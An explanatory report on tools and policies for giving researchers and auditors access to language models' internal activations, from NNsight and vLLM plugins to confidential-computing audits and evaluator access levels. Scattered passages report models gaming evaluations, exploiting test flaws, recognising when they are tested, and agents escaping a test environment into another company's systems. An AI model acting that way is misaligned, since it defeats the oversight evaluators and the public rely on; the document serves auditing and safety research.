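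In the tiny network from the ONNX example, the hidden layer produced *h* = (0, 3) and the answer was 7. Suppose a researcher wants to save *h* and then see what happens if the second number in *h* is 1 instead of 3.

| Where | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's computer | The researcher writes three instructions: save a copy of *h*, set its second number to 1, save the answer | Ordinary Python code |
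| Researcher's computer | NNsight records the instructions without running them, and sends them | An intervention graph |
| Server | The model runs as far as the hidden layer | *h* = (0, 3) |
| Server | A getter copies *h* | (0, 3) saved |
| Server | A setter passes the altered *h* to the next operation | *h* = (0, 1) |
| Server | The model finishes: 0.5 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 | Answer 3 |
| Researcher's computer | The saved values arrive | (0, 3) and 3 |

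The answer falls from 7 to 3, so the researcher learns how much it depended on that one number. The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, an experiment can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

The paper's example uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The prompt is "The truth is the". The researcher sets the values of three neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last token, and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The code refers to the layer by its name in the model's software, and setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF.

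The server returns only the values that the researcher marks for saving, so a researcher can analyse gigabytes of activations on the server and download a single number. It accepts only operations on an approved list and gives users no direct access to the weights. Many researchers can therefore share one running copy of a model, which Garçon's design did not allow.

### How fast it ran, and on which models

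The team timed activation patching, a common experiment in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. On a single machine, NNsight was about as fast as three existing libraries. It took 0.34 seconds for a batch of 32 examples on Llama 3.1 8B, and the others took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds.

Running experiments remotely on NDIF saved time mainly because the models were already loaded. The team compared it with a researcher's own session on a computing cluster, using Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on the cluster but was negligible on NDIF. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster for models with about 3 billion weights or more. The researcher saves time, but someone else has to pay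 for the hardware that keeps the models loaded.

NDIF was also much faster at patching than Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run part of a model. Petals sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back. The two were about equally fast when the researcher only wanted the model's output.

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) named Llama 3 405B as one of the larger models that NDIF would serve. David Bau, one of the project's researchers, expected the service to matter most for models with more than about 100 billion weights, which few academics could run themselves.

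### An offer to closed developers

NNsight was a standard in that anyone could use its published format, but it was still one team's software. It standardised how to write an experiment but not what to call the parts of a model, so a researcher who moves an experiment to a model with differently named layers has to change the names. NNsight also works only with PyTorch, so a developer that uses another framework would have to build its own version.

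A larger gap was the lack of access to closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge. They say it is technically feasible for companies to support their system while keeping model weights secret, and encourage companies to do so. NDIF's code is public, so a company could run the service on its own machines.

Bau's main safeguard against theft is a limit on how much data leaves the server. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If the server sent no more than 10 gigabytes a day to all users combined, copying the weights would take at least 200 days, and the operator would have time to notice. Such a limit is practical with NNsight because most experiments need only small downloads. But it works best against direct copying. With log-probabilities, small, ordinary replies revealed secret information, and a cap on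 volume would not necessarily prevent that.

Bau also argued that closed developers would benefit commercially, because other companies would invest more in building on models they could inspect and control. The argument is plausible, but the memo gives no evidence of such demand. OpenAI's rivals copied its chat completions interface to reach customers who already had software written for it. In 2024, though, most of the software written for NNsight belonged to academics, who could already run it on open-weight models.

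## 2025 and 2026: tools for reading internals spread among users of open-weight models

For years, reading an open-weight model's activations usually meant running the model in slow research software. By late 2026, several free tools could read them inside the inference server vLLM. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built one, IBM built another, and vLLM's developers added a more limited version.

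These tools are the best evidence that an interface to internals could spread through the market, as chat completions did. Open-source servers would first offer activations in a common format, and developers would use it to build safety monitors and other products. Companies that host open-weight models would then add the format to attract those developers, and companies with closed models would have to follow or lose customers to models that people can inspect. So far, open-source servers have begun to offer activations, though in many formats, while hosts and companies with closed models have done little to offer them.

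### Why companies want activations

One use is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and estimates something about them, such as whether a request is harmful. A probe can flag a request before the model writes anything, and it adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, timed a similar check for prompt injection. It measures how much of the model's attention goes to the developer's instructions, since a low score can mean that planted text has drawn attention away from them. A run took 1.060 seconds with no check, 1.072 with this one, and 1.153 when they ran a language model a second time to look for an attack.

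Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that few companies read activations live because the software makes it hard, not because they don't want to. The University of Maryland team has its own tool to promote, DMI. But DMI's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* points to public evidence of demand, dozens of requests for activations in vLLM's issue tracker.

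Reading activations from a busy server is hard because the server processes many users' tokens together. Suppose request A has a five-token prompt, while B and C each need one more token. vLLM puts all seven tokens in one table, with A in rows 1 to 5, B in row 6 and C in row 7. At the next step A also needs only one token, so the table has three rows and B is in row 2. A tool that kept steering row 6 would miss B, and in a fuller table it would change another user's answer.

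### vLLM-Lens

vLLM-Lens, which Alan Cooney developed at the UK AI Security Institute, is a plugin that solves this problem. The user sends an ordinary generation request with extra fields inside `extra_args`. `output_residual_stream` lists the layers whose activations the user wants. `apply_steering_vectors` contains the numbers to add, the layers and token positions to add them to, and a scale, much like *v* and *α* in the simple form of steering.

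The plugin removes these fields before generation starts and attaches hooks, short pieces of code that run whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. At each step, the hooks look up which rows belong to which request, then copy or change only those rows. This lets one user steer the model while another reads activations and a third just chats. The plugin moves the copied activations from the GPU to main memory, compresses them and returns them with the text.

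vLLM-Lens also works with Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models. A tester can question a model and run a lie-detection probe on its answers in the same test. Previously, researchers often generated the answers in vLLM and then loaded the model again in Hugging Face's Transformers library to read its activations.

The developers of vLLM-Lens compared its speed with that of other tools by generating 1,000 answers with Meta's OPT-30B and saving one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's version for vLLM and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research library. It was about 20 percent slower than vLLM with no activations saved. The lead over NNsight may not last, because in a provisional test a newer version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU, though it was 1.9 times slower on four.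 The developers also ran the tests on the cluster they had tuned vLLM-Lens for, and they did not test NNsight's remote service.

Speed matters most for large models, which can behave differently from small ones. Researchers had found that GLM-5, with about 750 billion weights, gamed its evaluations, and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, showed awareness of being tested. They didn't find these behaviors in smaller models. vLLM-Lens's developers ran three lie-detection probes on five open-weight models, using 371 role-play examples.

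| Model | Weights (billions) | GPUs | Time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM 5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

This kind of work can therefore now be done on a trillion-parameter model, but it took 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which few university groups can spare.

vLLM-Lens gives up flexibility for speed. It reads and changes only the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer adds to, and a researcher who wants anything else must edit the code. Auditors who want gradients still need slower software, because Ko and Chen list working backwards through a model's internals among the things vLLM supports poorly or not at all.

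### vLLM's own extraction, built for faster decoding

vLLM's developers had a different reason for adding activations. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses at once, which can make generation two to five times faster. The guesses are better if the draft model can see the large model's hidden states, so training a draft model takes a large collection of them.

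Such collections take up a lot of space. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, works through the example of Qwen3-8B, whose layers produce 4,096 numbers per token. For a text of 8,192 tokens and four layers stored at two bytes per number, the total is

8,192 × 4 × 4,096 × 2 = 268,435,456 bytes,

or about 268 megabytes. The usual way of putting binary data into a JSON reply makes it a third larger, about 358 megabytes, for a text that takes up a few dozen kilobytes. Schmitt-Ulms concludes that returning hidden states in the reply is not practical. vLLM-Lens does return them that way, which is reasonable for smaller requests. One layer of a 500-token text from the same model is only about 4 megabytes.

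vLLM instead saves the hidden states to a file and puts the file's location in the reply. To do this without slowing down ordinary users, its developers reused existing parts. vLLM could already pass hidden states to a draft model, so they made a dummy draft model that guesses nothing and only stores what it receives. vLLM then manages that data in the same way as the results it keeps from earlier tokens, and a separate component writes it to disk in the safetensors format.

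Users had asked for something simpler. In March 2025, *Added the option of returning hidden states* (Settheworldonfireiii, 2025) proposed a setting that would return these states when a request included a flag, but vLLM did not adopt it. On 6 March 2026, a maintainer referred another contributor, charlotte12l, to the new extraction feature as a more complete solution. On 28 May, vLLM described a new version of its library for training draft models, Speculators, that uses the feature.

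At first the feature saved hidden states only for the prompt. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, users can now include the model's answer by adding `kv_transfer_params` to an ordinary chat completions request. The same page lists "offline analysis of model internals" as a use, so researchers benefit from work done to make models run faster. But the feature can't steer a model, because draft models don't need steering. The operator also has to choose which layers to save when starting the server.

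vLLM's extraction feature also isn't designed for untrusted users. Users need access to the disk where vLLM saves the file, and if the operator lets them choose the location, they can write files anywhere on the server. The vLLM project therefore recommends allowing this only for trusted clients. Extraction may also slow the server considerably. In the rival tool DMI's own benchmark, with 32 requests at a time, vLLM's extraction reduced prompt-processing speed by about 42 percent, while DMI reduced it by about 3 percent.

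### IBM's vLLM Hook

IBM's researchers had methods that worked in research software but not in the servers that companies use. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) trace the project to a question from David Cox, a vice-president at IBM Research: "Do your techniques work on vLLM?"

A vLLM Hook user writes a configuration file that names the internal values to read or change. The example file for prompt injection lists 41 attention heads and limits collection to data from the last token. Attention heads are the units within a layer that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. In "passive" mode the tool copies the values without affecting the model's answer, and in "active" mode it changes the values. Developers can share the files, though each works only for one model and task.

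The tool gives access to parts of a model that vLLM-Lens and vLLM's own extraction don't. Contributors have used it to rank documents by relevance, find the database columns a question refers to and estimate whether an agent's next action follows a planted instruction. With the tool, steering a small Microsoft model took about 2.7 seconds, roughly as long as running it in vLLM without steering. Hugging Face's software took 25.1 seconds.

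Ko and Chen surveyed more than 600 papers from six AI conferences and found that vLLM's own extraction could support 12 percent of the methods. They put vLLM Hook's share at 100 percent, but that presumably includes methods that would first need a new module, since the November 2026 version comes with only three, for hidden states, attention data and steering. The 12 percent figure is more informative because it suggests that few of these methods can work with only the data that draft models need.

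IBM reports that its tool returns numbers equivalent to those from vLLM's extraction and uses less GPU memory. The project has a small following so far, with 154 GitHub stars, a form of bookmark, in August 2026.

### Many formats and no leader

SGLang, another open-source inference server, can also return hidden states, though this is off by default. It can also report which "experts" handled each token in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. SGLang added this feature, again, for training, because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers, needs the data.

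*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents another format, for companies that want to run probes on live traffic. The operator can have a probe stop an answer midway, and can choose whether the answer continues unchecked or ends if the probe takes too long.

| Tool | How the user asks | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | `output_residual_stream`, with a list of layers | Activations in the reply |
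| vLLM's extraction | Layers set when the server starts, options in `kv_transfer_params` | The location of a file |
| vLLM Hook | A configuration file and fields such as `output_qk` | Values in memory or on disk |
| SGLang | `return_hidden_states`, if the operator allows it | Hidden states in the reply |
| Undercurrent | A file in YAML, a common format for settings | The probe's verdict |
| NNsight | Python code, which becomes an intervention graph | Whatever the code saves |

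None of these is close to becoming the common format, and some are hard to combine. By default, Undercurrent needs an older version of the vLLM component that runs the model, while vLLM Hook needs the newer one. Undercurrent also supports only one minor version of vLLM, 0.28, because it relies on undocumented parts of vLLM that its developers may change.

Many researchers use none of these tools. *VERS* (2026), a November paper on steering models that reason before answering, uses its own hook inside vLLM. The code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) attaches a hook differently, which requires turning off one of vLLM's speed optimisations.

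Translating between the formats would be harder than translating between chat formats, which Ding found to differ mostly in arrangement, because two tools can return different numbers for what researchers would call the same activation. In vLLM's version of the Llama models, a layer passes on its last result and the running total as two separate lists, which the next layer adds. Suppose the last result is (0.5, −1) and the running total is (5, 2). The residual stream is their sum, (5.5, 1), but Khatri points out that a simple hook copies only the first list, (0.5, −1). Undercurrent and the hook in *VERS* both use the sum. The published example in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, which uses Llama 3.1 8B, takes the first list. If its version of vLLM worked as Khatri describes, a probe trained on the residual stream in other software would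 receive the wrong numbers without any error message.

A useful standard would therefore have to define each quantity exactly, as ONNX defines its operators. Even then, small differences would remain. Yu and colleagues found that most of their observation points left the model's output bit-for-bit identical, but that reading some attention values in 16-bit arithmetic changed the output slightly because doing so stopped the software from merging steps.

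The website Neuronpedia, which hosts interpretability tools, has made the most explicit attempt to establish a common tool. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes the site's open-source engine as "Fast, Standardized, and Easy-to-Use". Neuronpedia runs its own hosted models on the engine, so it has users from the start. But it appeared on 31 August 2026, too recently to tell whether others will build on it.

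The pressure to agree on one format may also be weak. OpenAI's format spread because thousands of existing applications needed it, whereas a probe is usually a short program that works with one model. Its author can often have a coding agent write the missing hook, an approach recommended on the vLLM-Lens page. However, the tool's developers found that such agents struggle with vLLM's inner workings. If adapters become easy enough to write, users can keep using many formats indefinitely.

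### Goodfire stops selling access by API

The startup Goodfire tried to sell access to model internals. In December 2024 it launched Ember, which it called "the first hosted mechanistic interpretability API". Customers could send requests to two of Meta's open-weight Llama models and adjust the models' "features", patterns of activity that Goodfire had matched to concepts such as conciseness. Goodfire found the features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into more readable parts. Early users included the Japanese internet company Rakuten and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

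Goodfire withdrew support for the demo interface and API in February 2026, according to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers. The company wasn't short of money, since it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion that same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). By then it was deploying what it called a "model design environment" with its customers and working alongside them.

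Goodfire's newer product, Silico, includes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a model. It costs companies $1,000 per user per month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Goodfire's chief technology officer. Projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can cost more than a million dollars. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents Silico as a way for customers to debug "your AI model".

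Goodfire's customers will evidently pay for interpretability, but they are buying expertise and results for models they control, so they already have the weights and need no access from anyone else. The end of Ember is weaker evidence about demand for activations themselves, because Ember sold features found with one method and Goodfire may have moved on from that method.

Goodfire also went ahead without a shared interface in its own research. To study Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model, its engineers modified a copy of SGLang. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that this version processed 14,000 tokens a second on each eight-GPU machine, so ten machines could process 3 billion tokens in six hours. The activations from a single layer filled about 33 terabytes after compression, and few hosts would send a customer that much data in any format.

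### Hosts and closed developers

Companies that host open-weight models have no secret weights to protect, so they should be the first to sell activations if customers want them. In May 2026, a researcher offered the host NEAR AI code that would pass requests for hidden states through its chat API and return the results (satojandro, 2026, *Preserve hidden state fields in chat completions*). The inference servers could produce hidden states, but NEAR AI's software dropped the fields for them. A maintainer replied that none of the company's servers had the feature switched on and asked what the researcher needed it for. One exchange is weak evidence about the whole industry, but the maintainer's question suggests that few customers had asked before.

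No closed frontier developer appears to offer activations through its public API. OpenAI could add an activations field to chat completions as easily as vLLM-Lens did, and the computing cost would not be much of an obstacle. If saving activations slows a server by 20 percent, the company can charge 25 percent more for those requests and still earn as much from each GPU.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, and commercial demand makes it worse. vLLM lists knowledge distillation, along with training draft models, as a use for its extraction feature. Distillation trains one model to imitate another, and the imitator can learn more with activations, which are thousands of numbers per layer for every token, than from the text alone. A closed developer that sold activations could be selling training data to its competitors. Customers who only want faster answers don't need activations, because the developer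 can train the draft model itself.

The same is true of monitoring. A bank worried about prompt injection wants the attacks stopped and may not care who reads the activations. The developer can run the probe and sell the bank the resulting warnings, much as Anthropic already uses its models' internals to help detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Customers who insist on running their own probes can switch to an open-weight model, but closed developers will feel pressure only if enough customers switch.

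Safety researchers can't switch so easily, because they can't use a probe on Kimi to find out whether Claude is concealing something. They also have much less to spend than a bank. Goodfire plans special prices and grants so that they can afford Silico, but these would not give them access to the internals of a model whose developer keeps its activations private.

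## 2025 and 2026: developers, evaluators and institutes try to agree on access

Customers have given closed developers little reason to sell activations, but the developers could still agree on a safe way to provide them. They all fear leaks and want governments and customers to believe their safety claims. With a common design, security experts could look for weaknesses once instead of at every company, and an evaluator could run the same test on every company's models.

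Such an agreement might also avoid the long holdouts in Farrell and Saloner's committee model, because no closed developer has a public activation format to defend. If all of them opened access to their models' internals at once, none would have to take the risk alone.

Evaluators also have to keep their test questions secret, because questions that reach a developer can end up in its training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

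Outside testers increasingly need access to model internals because models can often tell when someone is testing them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports a test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform, in which the model's reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an evaluation in 52 percent of cases. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators therefore need white-box access, for example to steer a model during a test.

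Outside testers have rarely had deep access to developers' models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the deepest access for outside testers of GPT-5 was to versions without safety filters or without training to refuse harmful requests. Nobody had continuous access for more than three weeks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues add in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public seldom sees.

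### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues published the most widely discussed attempt at a shared vocabulary, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They proposed three levels that combine access to a model with information about it, and intended these to match the vague standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

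| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal signals, such as log-probabilities or activations | Substantial | A large jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

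Evaluators also need time to build tests, or deep access is of little use to them. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In May 2026 a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adopted the three levels. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google supported the project.

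The labels already mean slightly different things in the two documents. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of white-box access (AL3), while the RUSI report puts it at AL2. The RUSI report also allows "selected activations" at AL2 without saying which. A developer could therefore give an evaluator with an AL2 contract activations from every tenth layer, or only log-probabilities, and claim in either case to have met the contract.

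Hurel and colleagues also rate each type of access for security risks, which range from model theft to forgotten accounts that stay open. They consider write access to a model's internals the most dangerous. Their table puts changes to activations, weights and safety controls in one category, although steering changes activations only during a request and fine-tuning changes the weights permanently. A developer that followed the ratings closely might refuse to allow steering because of risks that come mainly from changing weights.

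The report's suggested safeguards are closer to actual terms of access. Developers would make evaluators' credentials expire automatically and limit each API to one evaluation. Both sides would agree on how to log sessions, destroy data and report leaks. Hurel and colleagues found no international standard for any of these safeguards, and they call a common vocabulary "necessary but not sufficient".

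Also in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a second scale with a confusingly similar name, the "AI Assurance Levels". The levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, rate how much confidence an audit justifies. Deep access helps an audit reach a higher level, but so do interviews with staff and a review of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood co-authored both papers, so even collaborators have not settled on one scale.

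### What developers and evaluators have put in writing

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, would be a natural place for closed developers to agree on a design. In August 2025 it published a report on outside assessments, which can confirm a developer's own tests, apply independent ones or supply expertise the developer lacks. The report describes what members do or have considered, and states that standards "do not exist at this time". The Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and leaves shared rules on access and secure testing environments for later work.

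OpenAI's playbook, published on 29 May 2026, is more specific, but mostly about how to run and report tests. OpenAI asks evaluators to state what they are trying to show, describe the harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions), and check for cheating. METR, an evaluation organisation, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

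OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. Codex is a working common interface, but only for testing a model's behaviour. OpenAI has also given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' written reasoning since GPT-5. The playbook doesn't mention activations, and it doesn't settle how outsiders should test for misaligned goals, where access to internals could probably help most.

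The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has its own standard, AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues quote it as requiring "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". AEF-1 gives no concrete way to settle disagreements about what access is sufficient. For example, an evaluator could argue that a test for hidden goals needs activations, and a developer could answer that good prompts are enough.

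In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers called for evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed this and linked to posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella. The signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and be open about the access they had. They also ask each company to bring in several organisations.

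Embedding would be a big change, since most outside evaluators have never had access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). It could also make a shared interface seem less urgent. An evaluator working inside Anthropic could use the company's own tools for reading activations, if the company allowed it. But the evaluator would have to learn different tools at OpenAI, and nobody outside the two companies could repeat the tests.

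Embedded evaluators would still depend on the developer's goodwill. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1 for not addressing evaluators who soften a report in the hope of being invited back. Evaluators could face the same pressure when using an interface for model internals if developers decided who could use it. Shevlane's central host or Bucknall and Trager's independent review board would reduce that pressure, but none of the developers' documents adopts either.

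Government institutes have concentrated on methods. Their international network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects such guidance to make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

| Document | Words | Terms of access | Request format |
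|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum report | Three purposes of outside assessments | Members' practices, not binding | None |
| AEF-1 | – | "Sufficient" access, independence | None |
| Charnock and colleagues | Three access levels | Suggestions on when each level fits | None |
| Hurel and colleagues | The same levels and a list of risks | Suggested security controls | None |
| OpenAI's playbook | Terms for evaluation reports | Written reasoning for some evaluators | Codex, for behaviour only |
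| AI Evaluator Forum letter | – | Conditions for embedded evaluators | None |

### The Evaluation Instrumentation Interface

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, goes beyond words and terms and proposes a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" for studying a closed model's internals. The design combines confidential hardware, a set of permitted signals and a check on everything that leaves.

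The hardware relies on confidential computing, which works roughly like this in the systems that Trask and colleagues describe. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. When a protected area called an enclave starts up, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a new temporary key, so the company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software inside. The developer and the evaluator each check that this fingerprint matches the one they expect before sending in the weights and the test. They still have to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company won't collude against them.

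Inside the enclave, the interface would give evaluators signals they can analyse, but not the weights. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model recognises when it is being tested might collect one layer's activations for the last token of 1,000 prompts. With 8,192 numbers per prompt at two bytes each, that is about 16 megabytes. The evaluator could train a probe on the activations inside the enclave and ask to export only the probe's accuracy. The export check would allow this, and the activations would stay in the enclave.

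The paper claims only to limit the risk of theft, which is sensible because Carlini and colleagues showed how much a few log-probabilities could reveal. Strict export rules also hinder research. Someone exploring a model often doesn't know in advance what to look for, and a few approved summaries may leave out the pattern that matters.

According to the paper, the confidential hardware is ready, but someone still has to build and test the interface. The paper suggests three ways to arrange the system, which differ in whom each party must trust, to encourage more developers to take part.

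### A trial on GLM-5.1

In 2026, Alejandro Tlaie, who co-authored the three access levels, tested much of this idea on a large model for Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The model, GLM-5.1, has about 744 billion weights and ran on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in confidential hardware from a company called Tinfoil. Pour Demain used vLLM-Lens, the UK AI Security Institute's plugin, as the interface.

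Pour Demain's design lets an auditor capture activations, steer the model, see which experts handle each token and compute gradients for the input. It restricts and monitors what the auditor exports. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that confidential computing made runs with vLLM-Lens take 33 to 38 percent longer. They put the usual overhead for ordinary use of a model at 5 to 7 percent.

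Most of the difference comes from how vLLM-Lens reads activations. The processor normally sends the GPU hundreds of instructions to produce one token. vLLM saves time with a feature called CUDA Graphs, which records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The replay skips the Python hooks that copy activations, so vLLM-Lens has to turn the feature off. The processor and GPU then exchange many more messages, and confidential computing encrypts each one.

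| Setup | Ordinary | Confidential | Increase | Increase on GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The second row shows that the hooks themselves add little. McCann-Sayles and Verma list GLM-5.1's increases separately, so the 38 percent seems to come from a different model.

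The percentages also exclude the larger slowdown from losing CUDA Graphs. In the timed test, a run with vLLM-Lens on confidential hardware took nearly five times as long as ordinary vLLM on ordinary hardware (2.168 seconds against 0.445). The tool's developers had measured a slowdown of only about 20 percent, perhaps because they generated 1,000 answers, which gave the GPU more work per instruction. Developers could probably recover much of the lost speed by switching off CUDA Graphs only for the layers under study. Even a fivefold slowdown would be tolerable for many audits, which involve far fewer requests than a public service.

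The trial is weaker evidence about whether closed developers would take part. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so a leak would not have harmed its developer. A closed developer would also have to add hooks to its own software, which may not resemble vLLM.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind has tried confidential evaluation on a model whose weights are secret. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one set of tests with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another set with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

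The model ran on the evaluators' prompts inside an enclave on Google's cloud, with a single Nvidia H100 GPU. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes PySyft, the software that managed the exchange. Each party submitted its code and data, and nothing ran until both had approved it.

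Code is hard to approve when it is secret. PySyft's developers let a party black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other party can then trust code it can't fully read. NNsight's server protects shared models in a similar way.

Google couldn't fully meet this condition, because Gemini uses proprietary functions that would have taken too long to replace. AVERI went ahead knowing that it couldn't check all the code. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the name "double-blind" suggests, though they were still better protected than if they had sent their prompts through Google's ordinary API.

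The pilot apparently gave evaluators no access to the model's internals. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, which is black-box access (AL1). The enclave protected Google's weights, but its main purpose was to keep the test questions secret.

It still went further than a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK institute used the same approach with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. Developers of closed models now have an example of a rival putting a commercial model into such a system. The next technical step is to use many GPUs at once, since the largest models don't fit on one machine.

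Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck had shifted from computing to legal agreements, code review and coordination between people. A standard interface could remove some of that work. In their procedure, a developer may have to supply a mock version of its model so that evaluators can write compatible code, unless the model uses a standard API. Chat completions is such an API for text generation, but activations have no equivalent, so each developer would have to build a mock and each evaluator would have to learn it.

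### Agreement before a working interface

There is a good case that committees can't standardise something nobody has built. MCP and ONNX had users before they moved to foundations, and chat completions spread without any committee. None of the access documents of 2025 and 2026 defines a request that a program could send. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those anyone has put into practice.

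But vLLM-Lens already has a format, which works on models with a trillion weights and has now run on confidential hardware. Evaluators mainly lack permission to use anything like it on a closed model. That permission depends on questions that committees can usefully discuss, such as who qualifies, what they may export and who is liable for a leak. A standard contract and a list of operations that security experts had already approved would have saved work in Google's pilot.

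The greater danger is that developers will agree on too little. Katz and Shapiro pointed out that a joint standard needs every firm to take part, so the most secretive developer could insist on leaving out activations. The Frontier Model Forum's principle of minimum necessary information would support that position. A weak standard could make matters worse, because a company that refused to provide activations could say it already met the industry's rules.

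## 2024 to 2026: what laws and codes require, and what they leave open

A law could bind even a developer that would block or weaken a voluntary agreement. By December 2026 the European Union could compel developers to give its regulator access to their models, while American laws mostly required developers to describe their own testing. Neither EU nor American law had set a common format for model internals.

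### Why voluntary access may stay shallow

The economic argument for a law is that developers bear most of the burden of access while the public gets most of the benefit. A developer has to build and secure the interface, and it risks a leak and bad publicity. If an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw, the people who benefit most are those the model might have harmed.

Suppose access costs a developer 10 and earns it 4 in extra trust, while everyone else gains 20. Society would gain 14 overall, but the developer would lose 6, so it refuses. An agreement among several such developers wouldn't help, because each would still lose 6. Competition makes refusal more likely, since a developer whose flaws become public may lose customers to a rival that gave no access.

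In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. If a developer gives investigators so little access after a public failure, when it has good reason to reassure people, it will probably not give much more in ordinary times.

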